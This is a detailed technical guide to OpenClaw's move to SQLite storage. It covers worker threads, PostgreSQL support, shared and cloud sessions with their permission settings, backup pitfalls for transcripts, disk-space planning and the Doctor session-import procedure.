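The choice was still understandable, because synchronous transactions kept agents from holding the write lock while they waited for a model to respond. The new database probably caused shorter pauses than the old index during ordinary updates, but it also had to handle long transcripts, searches and integrity checks.

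The developers moved SQLite's work to worker threads, which run alongside the main thread in the same process. The main thread sends a worker a request and can handle Telegram messages while it waits for the result. Adding JavaScript's `await` keyword to the database calls would not have freed the main thread, because SQLite would still have run on the thread that called it.

According to OpenClaw's autumn documentation, a dedicated worker reads conversation history and prepares it for display. If several clients ask for the same page before the worker has started on it, they can share one read. When the result comes back, the Gateway checks again whether the user is allowed to see the session, because permissions may have changed in the meantime.

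By late November, OpenClaw had workers for both reading and writing. It kept up to four idle agent workers ready for further requests, for up to 30 minutes in the Gateway. If a fifth became idle, OpenClaw closed the one that had been idle longest. This meant it didn't have to reopen a database for every message or keep a worker for every agent.

Several threads can hold copies of the same row, and those copies go out of date when the row changes. After a worker commits a change, it issues a receipt that makes the other threads discard their old copies. If the parent renames a session, for instance, the next list of sessions should show the new name, even if another thread reads the list.

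This system depends on the Gateway being notified of every write. A separate program that changes the database directly sends no receipt, so the Gateway may continue to use the old values. OpenClaw therefore requires other programs to send their changes through the Gateway or wait until it has stopped. SQLite's locks would prevent two programs from writing at once but would not update the Gateway's copies.

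Workers also brought back a form of the lock problem. Before committing certain changes, a worker has to check with the main thread that the operation is still allowed. If the main thread is busy, the worker could hold the database's write lock while it waits. For some of these writes, OpenClaw now limits the wait to one second, after which the worker undoes the transaction, releases the lock and tries again.

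A worker can also fail after sending a commit but before reporting the result. In that case, OpenClaw treats the outcome as unknown and does not repeat the write, because doing so could apply the same change twice.

Moving a slow read to a worker keeps the Gateway responsive, but the person who asked for the data still has to wait. On Linux, OpenClaw tries to reduce this wait by loading recent data into the operating system's memory cache. It loads session details first, then up to 32 recent messages for each session that changed in the past 48 hours. Older conversations may still require slow disk reads.

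The developers also reduced the number of full integrity checks. In July, a background process scanned the databases about once a day, but the later design has no daily scan. After a clean shutdown, OpenClaw writes a small `.seal` file next to the database, and the next start can skip the full check if the database has not changed and its last full check was at most seven days ago. As a result, some silent damage may go unnoticed for longer.

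The move to workers was still incomplete in late November. OpenClaw kept a list of the places where the main thread accessed the database directly, and an automatic check meant to stop the list from growing. Some permission checks also remained synchronous. The documentation describes code that was still changing, so a given stable release may not have contained all of these improvements.

### PostgreSQL as an alternative

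The Gateway sends a request to a worker and receives the result later, as it would with a database on another computer. This similarity probably made it easier to support PostgreSQL, a database system that runs as a separate server.

SQLite was still the only supported database in September 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Storage changes and release preflight*. The developers were preparing to support PostgreSQL so that one Gateway could keep its data on another machine. They did not intend it to let several Gateways run the same agents. Each Gateway has its own queues and temporary claims on sessions, and a shared database would not coordinate these between Gateways.

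By late November, OpenClaw listed PostgreSQL as a supported alternative for both the shared state and the agents' data, though SQLite remained the default. Shared state required PostgreSQL 16 or later. The schema history still marked every agent schema from 25 onward as unreleased, including all those with PostgreSQL changes, so the option was documented before it had clearly reached a stable release.

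Even with PostgreSQL, local apps keep their private keys and access tokens in SQLite, so they do not have to fetch them from the Gateway's database before connecting to it.

OpenClaw stores transcript events in compressed form in SQLite, but it gives PostgreSQL the full text of each event because PostgreSQL has its own compression. To move an existing agent from SQLite to PostgreSQL, OpenClaw first decompresses the events. Users run `openclaw database port` to make the move before they select PostgreSQL in the configuration.

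OpenClaw uses the same schema numbers for SQLite and PostgreSQL, even when a change affects only one of them. Schemas 32 to 36 change how PostgreSQL searches or sorts data, but in SQLite they change only the version information. A build that supports schema 31 would still not open an SQLite database with schema 36. A PostgreSQL improvement could therefore leave someone who never uses PostgreSQL unable to return to an older build.

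## What SQLite contributes to shared cloud sessions

OpenClaw's developers used their own agents to build version 2.0, and they wanted to share tasks or hand them over. Rudolph recounts that they had no way to bring in a teammate without losing what the agent already knew. A colleague who opened a new session had to explain the task again because the agent didn't have the old transcript. Direct messages shared a session by default, but that put everyone's private chats with the agent into one conversation.

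The "shared cloud sessions" in Rudolph's announcement combine two features that also work separately. Sharing lets several people follow, join or take over a session through one Gateway. Cloud placement lets a session's work run on another machine.

### Where the work runs

"Cloud" refers to the machine that does the work. According to OpenClaw's *Cloud Sessions*, in its late November 2026 version, a session can run in three places:

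| Place | Machine | Permission needed to send work there |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway (default) | the computer that runs the Gateway | none listed |
| Paired device | a computer the user already owns, connected once with `openclaw connect` | write (`operator.write`) |
| Cloud worker | a temporary rented machine | administrator (`operator.admin`) |

Commands, file edits and other tools run on the chosen machine. The Gateway keeps the transcript, the model credentials, the record of where the session runs and the last synchronized project files. Calls to the language model also go through the Gateway, so a rented machine never receives the API key. OpenClaw described the same division on 27 August, three days before the release.

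Like other programs, a cloud worker isn't allowed to write to the agent database while the Gateway is running. It sends its part of the transcript to the Gateway, which saves it.

The Gateway can also run on a rented server, but OpenClaw does not call this a cloud session. A team will probably still want a hosted Gateway, because if the Gateway runs on someone's laptop, nobody can use it once the laptop is closed.

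A session can move between machines, but not in the middle of a turn. If the agent is busy, OpenClaw returns an error without interrupting the work, and the user has to try again later.

If a cloud worker disappears, the conversation survives, but file changes since the last synchronization may be lost. When a worker stops normally, the Gateway copies the changes before it shuts down. If a paired device goes offline, its session waits for the device to return. The user can instead continue on the Gateway from the last synchronized files, which discards any newer changes on the device.

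### From one person to another

Suppose the parent has promised the school a web page where families can sign up for the trip. The agent has built half of it on a cloud worker when the parent has to travel, so their partner takes over. OpenClaw's *Multi-user mode*, as it stood on 5 December 2026, describes how such a handover works.

Both people need their own sign-in. If they use the same token or password, the Gateway treats them as one person, according to OpenClaw's September release notes, *v2026.9.2*.

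The parent opens the session, types `@`, selects the partner from a list and adds "can you finish this?" Typing the partner's name without selecting it notifies nobody. If the partner's role allows access by invitation only, sending the message also gives them access to the session. Only the session's creator or an administrator can invite people this way. In v2026.9.2, a mention could notify people but not give them access to a conversation they couldn't read.

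Because the message starts with the partner's name, the Gateway treats it as addressed to the partner, and the agent does not answer. The agent receives the message as context on its next turn, so its context includes the handover.

The partner finds the message under Notifications and opens the session. OpenClaw's *Session synchronization and attachment* explains that the browser, phone app and terminal all show the same session from the Gateway, without copying its transcript, so the parent can keep following the work from a phone while the partner continues at a computer.

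The parent can also make the partner the session's owner, the person currently responsible for it. The agent then follows the partner's personal instructions in that session, even when someone else is writing. The parent remains the creator, which is a permanent role. The creator and administrators still control sharing, and only they can archive the session.

Now the partner writes, "Add a field for allergies." The Gateway checks that the partner is allowed to write, saves the message under their name and adds them to the list of participants. The agent receives the message with context from the existing transcript, so it can tell which fields the page already has.

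If the agent is still working on the cloud worker when the message arrives, the message waits in a queue. If the worker has shut down, the message starts a replacement. An administrator can, for example, have workers shut down after two idle hours to save money. The parent could stop working at noon, and the partner could continue in the evening on a different machine with the same conversation and files.

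The session keeps the model account that the parent's settings selected, so the provider may charge the parent for the partner's messages.

### What the database adds

Sessions moved into SQLite with schema 4, and the tables for sharing came with schema 15, so OpenClaw's developers built sharing on top of the new storage. This supports a modest inference that SQLite helped make sharing possible. The developers do not say that it did, and the release notes for v2026.8.1 describe the new storage, remote work and sharing under separate headings.

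The benefit of a database is clearest with invitations. OpenClaw commits the partner's access together with the invitation message, so a crash cannot leave the partner invited to a session they can't open. OpenClaw then sends the notification separately. If the notification fails, the Gateway reports to the sender that the message arrived but the notification did not.

The database also gives a shared session a lasting identity, because its list of participants belongs to the session node and survives a reset. Keeping those people apart takes more than a list of ids. Suppose the partner's profile on the Gateway and an unrelated Telegram user both have the id 42. Since schema 18, the database has identified a participant by three values together: the session key, the source of the identity and the id. In simplified form, the two people now have separate rows:

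| Session key | Source of the identity | Id |
|---|---|---|
| `trip-page` | Gateway profile | 42 |
| `trip-page` | Telegram | 42 |

Older versions could mix up when a profile and a messaging account had taken part. OpenClaw explains that the migration could not separate these times, so it kept the participants and marked the doubtful times as unknown.

If the database does not show that an old session's creator had a Gateway profile, only an administrator can manage who sees the session. Making the parent its owner does not help, because ownership does not give control over sharing.

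The databases also help with remote work. According to OpenClaw, they had a table for moves between machines by late November. After a restart, the Gateway keeps a session's cloud machine and can continue there, but it does not automatically repeat a tool call the restart interrupted.

SQLite probably made sharing easier to build and safer in a crash, but sharing does not depend on SQLite in particular. OpenClaw's later support for PostgreSQL suggests that another database with transactions would have worked as well. Text files could also have stored the members and participants, but adding each new participant would have meant rewriting the entries of all other sessions in the old index.

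The Gateway lets two people use the same session. Because the agent database uses WAL, the partner's laptop could not safely open it over a network drive. The laptop instead connects to the Gateway, which identifies the partner, checks their permissions and sends new messages to every open browser.

Some of what people share never enters the database. While the partner types, the parent can see the unsent text, but the Gateway does not save it or give it to the model. Project files move separately from the transcript, as changes to a Git working copy or as saved checkpoints.

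### Who can read and write

In version 2.0, another person could have permission to read a session, suggest changes, work in a draft or participate directly. By December, OpenClaw's documentation called the corresponding settings Read-only, Suggest, Draft and Shared:

| Setting | Effect for other signed-in people |
|---|---|
| Read-only | they can read the conversation |
| Suggest | they can propose messages, which someone with permission has to accept |
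| Draft | the session stays out of their sidebars until someone publishes it |
| Shared | they can write to the agent themselves |

A person's role can restrict them further. The December documentation describes drafts as a way to keep unfinished work out of other people's view, although "work in a draft" in the release notes sounds like a permission for those people. Administrators can still see drafts.

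If the partner suggests "publish the page" and the parent accepts, the agent carries out the request with the parent's permissions. The message appears under the parent's name, with a small label crediting the partner. The parent should therefore read a suggestion as carefully as a command of their own before accepting it.

Public access is a separate switch that none of the four settings turns on. If the creator or an administrator turns it on, anyone with the link can read the conversation, including messages added later, without signing in.

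The developers warn in the release notes that the sharing controls "are not tenant isolation or a security boundary". Tenants are separate customers or groups whose data a shared service must keep apart. OpenClaw cannot guarantee this separation because anyone who can operate an agent can make it do anything it is able to do. If the agent can read the parent's email, the partner can open a new session and ask for that email, even if the parent has kept their own sessions as drafts.

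Roles do not solve this. OpenClaw's security documentation calls them "collaboration guardrails" and says to treat anyone who can change the files in `~/.openclaw` as a trusted operator. A session key offers no protection either, because it selects a conversation without proving that someone may open it.

In v2026.8.1, after a person lost access, their browser could briefly keep showing controls they were no longer allowed to use, until the page refreshed or the Gateway rejected the action. The Gateway would still check any new message they tried to send.

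In December, OpenClaw described a firmer procedure in which removing someone from a session also stops any reply they have started, along with its commands and helper agents, and keeps the partial text. Changing the session to Draft does not stop a reply already in progress, so a parent who wants to halt somebody's work should remove that person. Even then, any history that the Gateway has already begun to send may arrive.

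### Incognito sessions and the browser snapshot

Incognito sessions are one of two features that keep conversation text outside the agent database. An incognito session exists only in the Gateway's memory and ends 24 hours after it starts, even if the Gateway does not restart, according to OpenClaw's *Session Management* page. Using the session does not extend the limit. When the time is up, the Gateway stops any unfinished work and deletes the conversation without archiving it.

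On a Gateway with several users, only administrators can see incognito sessions, and mentions do not work in them, so the parent cannot hand one over in the usual way. Whoever runs the Gateway can still watch an incognito session live.

The agent keeps its normal tools during an incognito session, so if it saves a list of children's allergies to a file, the file remains after the conversation is gone. OpenClaw also keeps audit records, though without the text of the messages.

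Sharing can also increase the number of unencrypted snapshots that the 2.0 browser app keeps to start faster. If the parent and the partner open the session on their own laptops, each browser may keep some of the session's text, and whoever looks after the Gateway can't control those copies. It is unclear whether removing a person from a session also deletes the snapshot from their browser.

It is also unclear how much time the snapshot saves. Pogorelec reports that the app's startup time fell from about 1.6 seconds to 575 milliseconds in a test with a simulated Gateway. But JavaScript requests during startup also fell, from 140 to 45, which could explain much of the improvement.

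### Agents that can read each other's conversations

Version 2026.9.2 changed the default so that agents with session tools could read and search the conversations of other agents on the same Gateway, including other users' transcripts. OpenClaw warned about this near the top of the release notes and told people to review their settings before upgrading.

Suppose the parent runs one agent for the family and another for a small business. Each agent has its own database, but one Gateway can open both, so separate files do not make the conversations private. After the upgrade, an employee could ask the business agent to search the family's sessions. Incognito sessions are an exception because agent tools in other sessions cannot find them.

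The parent can restrict this with `tools.sessions` and `tools.agentToAgent`, two groups of settings named in OpenClaw's security documentation. They control which sessions an agent can see and which agents can reach each other. The parent has to set the limits explicitly, because omitting the settings now gives the wider access.

The release notes require separate Gateways for people who do not trust each other. The December documentation also mentions separate agents as a way to keep people out of each other's sessions, but under the new defaults this works only if someone also narrows the settings. The same administrators still control all the agents on one Gateway.

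The parent could put the business agent on a second Gateway and keep sharing the family Gateway with their partner. The second Gateway should preferably run on another computer or under another operating-system account, so that the business agent's tools cannot simply open the family's files. The parent would lose easy handovers between the two, because each Gateway keeps its own sessions and an employee on one cannot take over a session on the other.

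## Backing up and making room before the upgrade

A verified backup made just before the upgrade may contain none of the conversations the upgrade will move. OpenClaw's *Rollback and recovery* (version of 9 September 2026) warns that the portable archive made by `openclaw backup create` omits matching JSONL transcripts on older file-backed installations, even when nothing is writing to them anymore. A parent who follows Pogorelec's advice on v2026.7.1 could get an archive that passes verification but lacks the school-trip conversation.

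The `--verify` check does not report the missing transcripts because OpenClaw leaves them out on purpose. In the file-backed releases, the check confirmed only that the archive had one manifest (a list of its sources and layout), that no path led outside the archive, and that everything the manifest declared was there.

The command skips them because an archive records each file's size along with its contents, and a transcript that grows during copying no longer matches the recorded size. The July documentation said the skipped files had "no restoration value", but this was wrong for releases that kept each conversation in one of those files.

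### Which releases leave out transcripts

The backup command first appeared in v2026.3.8 on 9 March 2026, according to realvco's *v2026.3.8* (2026), an outside summary of that release. Older installations don't have it. A copy of OpenClaw's March documentation doesn't mention skipping transcripts, so the earliest archives may have included them, or the documentation may have been incomplete.

On 31 May, OpenClaw's *Backup*, the reference page for the command, listed "active agent session transcripts" among the files the command skips. OpenClaw shipped the same wording with release 2026.6.9 and still used it on 9 July, four days before v2026.7.1. The September warning shows that finished conversations aren't safe either, although the word "active" could suggest they are.

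Under the exact rule, which OpenClaw had published by late November, the command skips files ending in `.jsonl` or `.log` anywhere under `agents/<agentId>/sessions/`. The `sessions.json` index doesn't match, so it stays in the archive. If v2026.7.1 used the same rule, restoring its archive would bring back the list of conversations without their messages.

Users can check their own archive by counting the transcripts on disk and in the archive:

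```
find ~/.openclaw/agents -path '*/sessions/*' -name '*.jsonl' | wc -l
tar -tzf <archive.tar.gz> | grep -c '/sessions/.*\.jsonl$'
```

If the first number is 188 and the second is 0, the archive has no transcripts. A search for paths that begin with `.openclaw/agents/` finds nothing even in a good archive, because OpenClaw puts everything under a folder named after the time of the backup.

For these installations, OpenClaw recommends stopping the Gateway and taking a filesystem, volume or virtual-machine snapshot. A snapshot captures a whole storage area at one moment, whatever the files in it are called. The advice applies to v2026.7.1 and earlier, the extended-stable v2026.7.35, and 2.0 installations that have not completed the import. Once the conversations are in the agent database, the portable archive includes them.

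OpenClaw's upgrade instructions make it easy to overlook the need for a separate copy of the transcripts. In late October, they still told users with file-backed history to stop the Gateway, run `openclaw backup create --verify` and then run `openclaw doctor --fix`. Those steps alone don't leave users with a separate copy. The import keeps the original files, so a failed import need not destroy them, but both copies are on the same disk and a disk failure would destroy them.

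### What a complete recovery point holds

Going back requires everything the old installation used. The parts below follow OpenClaw's September list, with the legacy files added. The last column applies the backup documentation to a file-backed release:

| Part | Where it is | In the portable archive? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw package | package manager, source checkout or container image | no |
| Configuration | `openclaw.json` | yes |
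| Shared state database | `state/openclaw.sqlite` | yes |
| Every agent database | `agents/<id>/agent/`, or a custom folder | yes, if under the state directory |
| Index of sessions | `sessions.json` | probably |
| Transcripts | `.jsonl` files under `sessions/` | no |
| Workspaces, the agents' working folders | set in the configuration | yes, unless the user excludes them |
| Credentials | databases, `credentials/` and other files | yes, in the standard locations |
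| Originals kept by earlier migrations | next to the files they replaced | not `.jsonl` files under `sessions/` |

To use a backup from v2026.7.1, the user needs the package for a build that can read it. The archive's manifest records the version, but the user has to reinstall the program separately. The configuration also records the version that last changed it, in `meta.lastTouchedVersion`, and an older build may reject a configuration changed by a newer one.

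All the parts should come from the same backup. OpenClaw warned in October against combining a database from before an update with another from after it. For example, if somebody restored the old agent database but kept the new shared one, the shared database could record the import as finished even though the agent database had no conversations.

The current sign-ins are in the agent database. Files with names like `auth-profiles.json.sqlite-import.<id>.bak` are left over from an earlier migration, although they look like saved credentials. Restoring the JSON files alone does not bring the current sign-ins back.

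The updater's safety copies don't replace a backup either. In September, `openclaw update` automatically kept a copy of the configuration only. By October it could also keep snapshots of the databases, but it normally removed them once the new version was running successfully. The installed updater controls much of this process, so someone upgrading from v2026.7.1 can't count on protections added in a later release.

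### Copying a database with its WAL

The WAL matters before the upgrade too, because a file-backed release may already keep sign-in data in SQLite.

Suppose an agent database is 300 MB after its last checkpoint, and the Gateway then commits 2 MB of changes, including a renewed sign-in token. Those changes are in `openclaw-agent.sqlite-wal`. If the parent copies only `openclaw-agent.sqlite`, the copy will lack the new token, but it can still open normally and pass an integrity check because it is a consistent database from a few minutes earlier.

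Copying both files while the Gateway runs is also unsafe. The parent's computer might copy the main file first. SQLite could then move the 2 MB from the WAL into the main file and start reusing the WAL for newer changes. If the computer copied the WAL after that, neither file in the backup would contain the 2 MB.

OpenClaw's backup command avoids this by copying the data through SQLite. In July, it used `VACUUM INTO`, which writes the committed contents to a new database file. By 12 August, OpenClaw's *Backups* described SQLite's online backup function followed by compaction. Both methods include committed changes from the WAL and produce one complete file. When restoring that file, the user must not leave an old `-wal` or `-shm` file beside it, since those belong to a different database.

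An ordinary file copy works once every program that uses the databases has stopped, as long as it includes any `-wal` and `-shm` files. A clean shutdown normally leaves nothing in the `-wal` file, but a crash can leave committed changes there.

### The backup procedure

The backup has to come before `openclaw update` because the update can run the import itself. The steps below make a portable archive, which contains database copies that OpenClaw has prepared safely, and a cold copy, which contains the transcripts. The cold copy is an ordinary copy of the state directory made while the Gateway is stopped.

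**1. Record the versions.** The command line and the background service can belong to different installations and use different copies of Node.js. In October, OpenClaw recommended comparing them before an upgrade:

```
openclaw --version
openclaw gateway status --deep
node -p "process.execPath + ' ' + process.version"
```

The parent should save the output with the backup. If the terminal shows one OpenClaw version and the service runs another, the service's version matches the data. An older release may not show all the details described in the October documentation.

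**2. Stop the Gateway.** The command is `openclaw gateway stop`. On Linux, programs that the Gateway started can keep running after the service stops and may still write to the Gateway's files. The service status shows whether any are still running.

The portable archive can be made while the Gateway is running, but stopping the Gateway first gives a more consistent copy. OpenClaw copies the configuration and databases one after another, so an archive made while the agent is working can contain one database from just before a change and another from after it. The June documentation did not describe any special handling of SQLite files, so on those releases it is safer not to assume there is any.

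**3. Create the portable archive.** It should go to a different disk:

```
openclaw backup create --output /media/backup --verify
```

OpenClaw rejects a backup output folder inside the state directory or a workspace. If an agent uses the whole home directory as its workspace, OpenClaw rejects even `~/Backups`. In the file-backed releases, the backup command also stops if the configuration is invalid, unless the user adds `--no-include-workspace`. The user then needs to copy the workspaces separately.

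**4. Make the cold copy.** With the standard layout, an ordinary archiving command is enough:

```
tar -czf /media/backup/openclaw-state.tar.gz -C ~ .openclaw
```

Agent folders, workspaces and credentials outside `~/.openclaw` need separate backups. If `~/.openclaw` is a link to another folder, the parent should copy the linked folder itself, because this command would save only the link.

The backup copy should not use hard links to save space. A hard link is a second name for the same file, so the backup would change whenever the original did. It would also block the upgrade, because Doctor will not import a `sessions.json` file or transcript that has another hard link, according to OpenClaw's October documentation.

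**5. Protect the backup.** Anyone who obtains either copy may be able to use the parent's accounts. In September, OpenClaw's *Docker networking, providers, and storage* stated that the databases hold current OAuth tokens as plain text. These tokens let a program into an account without its password. The files should be readable only by their owner (`chmod 600`), and a copy that leaves the house should be encrypted. If a backup leaks, the parent has to replace the credentials, because deleting the file does not cancel them.

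**6. Test the copy.** The parent can unpack it into an empty private folder and look for a known conversation:

```
mkdir -m 700 ~/restore-test
tar -xzf /media/backup/openclaw-state.tar.gz -C ~/restore-test
grep -rl "school trip" ~/restore-test/.openclaw/agents/main/sessions
```

The last command should print the name of a transcript. The test folder should also contain the same number of `.jsonl` files as the live directory. If `sqlite3` is installed, running `PRAGMA integrity_check;` on each database in the test folder should return `ok`.

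The portable archive needs a separate test. The June and July documentation listed commands to create and verify an archive but none to restore it, so on those releases the user unpacks it by hand and uses `manifest.json` to see where each part belongs. By late November, `openclaw backup restore <archive> --target <folder>` could check the databases and then unpack the archive into a new or empty folder. It never overwrites the live installation.

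Starting a second Gateway from the test folder would be risky because it could answer the same Telegram messages and run the same scheduled jobs. The parent should delete the folder after the test, since it contains working credentials.

The Gateway should then stay off until the upgrade. If the parent starts it again and the agent answers ten messages, the backup won't include them.

### Archive, cold copy or snapshot

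The three methods differ most in whether they include the old transcripts:

| | Portable archive | Cold copy of the state directory | Volume or VM snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old JSONL transcripts | no | yes | yes |
| Data outside the state directory | sources that OpenClaw finds | only if copied separately | yes, if on the same volume |
| OpenClaw package | no | normally no | if it is on the same volume |
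| Downtime | none required | as long as the copy takes | usually short |
| Checked by OpenClaw | yes | no | no |
| Restoring | put each part back as the manifest shows | replace one directory | return the whole volume to its earlier state |

For a family running OpenClaw on a laptop, a cold copy is probably the best way to save the transcripts. It needs no special storage system and makes it easy to retrieve a single conversation. Copying 4 GB takes 40 seconds at an assumed 100 MB per second, though compression can make it slower.

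A snapshot is more convenient on a rented server if the provider offers one, but restoring it also rolls back everything else on the volume. Some snapshots depend on the same storage as the original, so they do not protect against that storage failing unless the user exports a copy.

After the import, the portable archive becomes much more useful, and users can also back up one database at a time. In August, OpenClaw suggested taking scheduled snapshots with `openclaw backup sqlite create` and copying databases continuously with Litestream, a separate open-source program. Litestream sends only the changed parts of a database to online storage, but it doesn't copy the configuration or workspaces.

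### Disk space for 4 GB of old conversations

During the import, the old files, a temporary database and the new agent database exist at the same time. The temporary database lets Doctor prepare long transcripts without holding all of them in memory. It goes on the system's temporary volume, which may be separate from the one that holds `~/.openclaw`.

OpenClaw gives no fixed ratio between the size of the old files and the space needed, and warns that the SQLite database can be larger than the JSONL it came from. The example below assumes that each database is 25% larger than the old files and that the WAL grows as large as the new database:

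| Data | Assumed size | Volume | Free space needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy files | 4 GB | state | 0 GB (already there) |
| New agent database | 5 GB | state | 5 GB |
| WAL | 5 GB | state | 5 GB |
| Temporary database | 5 GB | temporary | 5 GB |

The state volume therefore needs 10 GB free and the temporary volume 5 GB. If both folders are on the same disk, that disk needs 15 GB free, and the data take up 19 GB at the peak.

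Archiving the old files takes no extra space, because Doctor moves them within the same filesystem instead of copying them. They still take up their 4 GB after the import, until the user runs a separate cleanup.

These figures leave out some smaller or less predictable needs. If an agent database cannot yet return unused space to the disk, it needs a full `VACUUM` (SQLite's command for rebuilding a database) after the import. The rebuild can require temporary space for another copy of the database, about 5 GB here. If SQLite writes that copy to the temporary volume before Doctor has removed its own temporary database, that volume needs 10 GB.

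A cold backup on the state volume could take up another 4 GB or more, which is another reason to use a different disk. Unpacking it for the test takes the same amount of space again until the parent deletes the folder.

These commands show the size of the session folders and the space available on both volumes:

```
du -sh ~/.openclaw/agents/*/sessions
df -h ~/.openclaw "${TMPDIR:-/tmp}"
```

On some Linux systems, `/tmp` is in memory, so a 5 GB temporary database could exhaust the RAM of a small server even if its disk is nearly empty. Doctor also loads individual transcript records into memory, and OpenClaw gives no fixed memory requirement or import time.

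Many installations will need far less space. At the same assumed ratios, 40 MB of old files would need 100 MB free on the state volume and 50 MB on the temporary volume.

### Installations in containers

A container packages a program with the files it needs to run. Upgrading normally replaces the container with one built from a newer image, and anything stored only inside the old container is lost. The state directory must be on a persistent volume or in a folder on the host computer before the upgrade.

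OpenClaw's Docker setup, as documented on 10 September 2026, connects three locations to the host:

| Host setting | Path in the container | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| `OPENCLAW_CONFIG_DIR` | `/home/node/.openclaw` | configuration, databases and sessions |
| `OPENCLAW_WORKSPACE_DIR` | `/home/node/.openclaw/workspace` | workspace |
| `OPENCLAW_AUTH_PROFILE_SECRET_DIR` | `/home/node/.config/openclaw` | key for some older credentials |

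If these settings are missing, the setup uses folders under the host user's home directory. If the `HOME` variable is also missing, it uses `/tmp`, which many systems clear when they restart. The container would start normally in either case, so the host paths are worth checking under `Mounts` in the output of `docker inspect <container>`.

All three locations belong in the backup. The key directory is outside the state directory, so copying `~/.openclaw` alone misses it. That directory only helps recover certain older encrypted credentials and does not protect the current tokens in SQLite.

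Replacing the container can also delete the portable archive. By default, OpenClaw writes the archive to the current folder inside the container and rejects the mounted state and workspace folders as destinations. The user needs to either mount another folder for the archive or copy it to the host before replacing the container. With the standard setup, it is simpler to stop the container and copy the three folders on the host.

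The image is the container's equivalent of the OpenClaw package. The exact version or the image's digest, a code that identifies its contents, is a safer record than the label `latest`, which may point to 2.0 by the time somebody needs the old image.

Disk space needs a separate check because `/tmp` inside the container may be on the disk where Docker keeps its own data. In the 4 GB example, that disk would need 5 GB for the temporary database, and the mounted state volume would need the other 10 GB.

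The same concern applies on Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across several machines. ClawBeat's *Migrating OpenClaw from Helm to Kustomize Without Data Loss* (2026), a machine-written summary of a user's Medium post, describes an upgrade from 2026.4.8 to 2026.9.2 that also replaced the deployment files. The user had to attach the existing persistent volume and prevent the new deployment's startup container from overwriting the old configuration. As with any WAL database, the volume should not be a network folder.

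## Importing old sessions and checking the result

Once there is a tested backup on another disk and the Gateway is off, the parent can install the new release. It should be later than v2026.8.1, because OpenClaw's notes for v2026.8.2 list fixes for two faults in the move to SQLite. The updater could report success even though the session migration was incomplete. Doctor could also keep its database connections open after an import finished, which prevented the Gateway from starting.

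Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026), a third-party collection, lists 2026.11.3 as the newest stable release as of 10 November 2026. The extended-stable channel reached 2026.9.37 on the same day. That release is based on code from the end of September, after the move to SQLite, so anyone upgrading to it from v2026.7.35 also has to import their old sessions.

### The upgrade in order

If the parent installed OpenClaw with npm, a package manager for Node.js programs, the sequence is:

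```
openclaw gateway stop
npm install -g openclaw@2026.11.3
# preview
openclaw doctor --session-sqlite inspect --session-sqlite-all-agents
# count what can be imported
openclaw doctor --session-sqlite dry-run --session-sqlite-all-agents --json

# import
openclaw doctor --fix

# check
openclaw doctor --session-sqlite inspect --session-sqlite-all-agents --json
openclaw gateway start
```

The first `inspect` shows what SQLite holds before the import, and `dry-run` counts what Doctor could import from the legacy files. `doctor --fix` performs the import. The second `inspect` gives new counts to compare with those from the dry run, so it's worth saving both outputs.

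The `npm` line replaces `openclaw update` because the updater can run the import before anyone has seen a dry run. But it also skips the updater's safety checks. According to OpenClaw's notes for v2026.8.1, these check whether Node.js is compatible and which package manager owns the installation before the updater replaces anything. Plugins may also need a separate update.

For a small installation with a good backup, it is simpler to run `openclaw update` and then the second `inspect`. A dry run is more useful if the history is long or the old index has already caused errors.

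Problems with pnpm, Node.js or SQLite can interrupt the upgrade before Doctor reaches the sessions. People on 2026.7.1 who use the package manager pnpm 11 have to run `pnpm add -g openclaw@latest` once by hand. OpenClaw doesn't upgrade Node.js, and from v2026.8.1 onwards it doesn't open its databases with versions of Node.js and SQLite that are vulnerable to WAL corruption. The error message shows whether to upgrade Node.js or the system's SQLite library.

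The third is an old configuration. OpenClaw told users with retired settings to run `doctor --fix` before 18 September 2026. Anyone upgrading from v2026.7.1 after that date may have to correct some settings by hand.

### The general repair and the targeted modes

For most upgrades, it is enough to run `openclaw doctor --fix`, which migrates the database schemas, imports the sessions and repairs other stored state. According to OpenClaw's late October documentation, the command covers every configured agent, including those with databases in custom folders. If one of these databases still needs a schema migration afterwards, Doctor prints its path and exits with an error instead of printing "Doctor complete".

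The targeted modes, which start with `openclaw doctor --session-sqlite`, deal only with sessions:

| Mode | What it does | Changes stored data |
|---|---|---|
| `inspect` | counts what is in SQLite and reports problems with legacy files | no |
| `dry-run` | reads the legacy files and counts what Doctor could import | no |
| `import` | copies the legacy files into SQLite, then archives them | yes |
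| `validate` | compares the remaining legacy files with SQLite | no |
| `compact` | rebuilds agent databases to free disk space | yes |

Two more modes, `recover` and `restore`, are for failed imports and downgrades.

These modes are useful for getting a preview, retrying one of several agents, or importing sessions kept in an unusual place. For an upgrade from v2026.7.1, `doctor --fix` is the better choice for the import itself, because the old database also needs to move from schema 1 to the current schema.

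`import` and `compact` can run only when the Gateway is stopped. They take the lock that a Gateway takes at startup and hold it until they finish. On Linux, Doctor also stays blocked while any program the Gateway started is still running. The read-only modes do not take the lock, and by late October OpenClaw's documentation allowed `inspect` and `validate` to run alongside the Gateway. The counts can then change between two reads if the agent saves new messages.

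By default, a targeted mode covers only the default agent. If the parent has a family agent and a business agent and leaves out `--session-sqlite-all-agents`, the report can show no problems while the business agent's sessions are still in files. `--session-sqlite-agent <id>` selects a single agent.

The `--session-sqlite-store <path>` option selects a particular `sessions.json` or database. If the path is mistyped, `dry-run`, `import` and `validate` may find no targets and raise no error, so the user should check the number of targets in the report. The same happens if the path leads to a `.sqlite` file, because these three modes look only for legacy files.

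### What happens during the import

OpenClaw's September documentation describes an import that leaves the original transcripts alone until the new copies have passed a check. In outline, Doctor works through these steps:

1. It takes the lock and reads `sessions.json` and the JSONL transcripts.
2. It copies the transcripts into a temporary SQLite database and makes repairs there, for example to the branches of a conversation.
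3. It writes the sessions and events to the agent database.
4. It checks the new rows and compares the number of events with the legacy files.
5. It writes a migration manifest to `~/.openclaw/session-sqlite-migration-runs/`. For each file, the manifest gives the original path and the path in the archive.
6. It moves the legacy files to the archive.
7. It copies the WAL into the main database file, checks the database and frees unused space if the database's settings allow it.

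Doctor deletes the temporary database when the operation finishes. It never resumes an interrupted import from that database, so if the power fails during step 2, the import has to start again from the untouched legacy files.

If the power fails after step 3, some conversations may exist both in SQLite and in the old files. The next run uses both the original files and the sessions already saved. If the power fails during step 6, only some transcripts will have moved, but Doctor can still find them all because the manifest was on disk before the first move.

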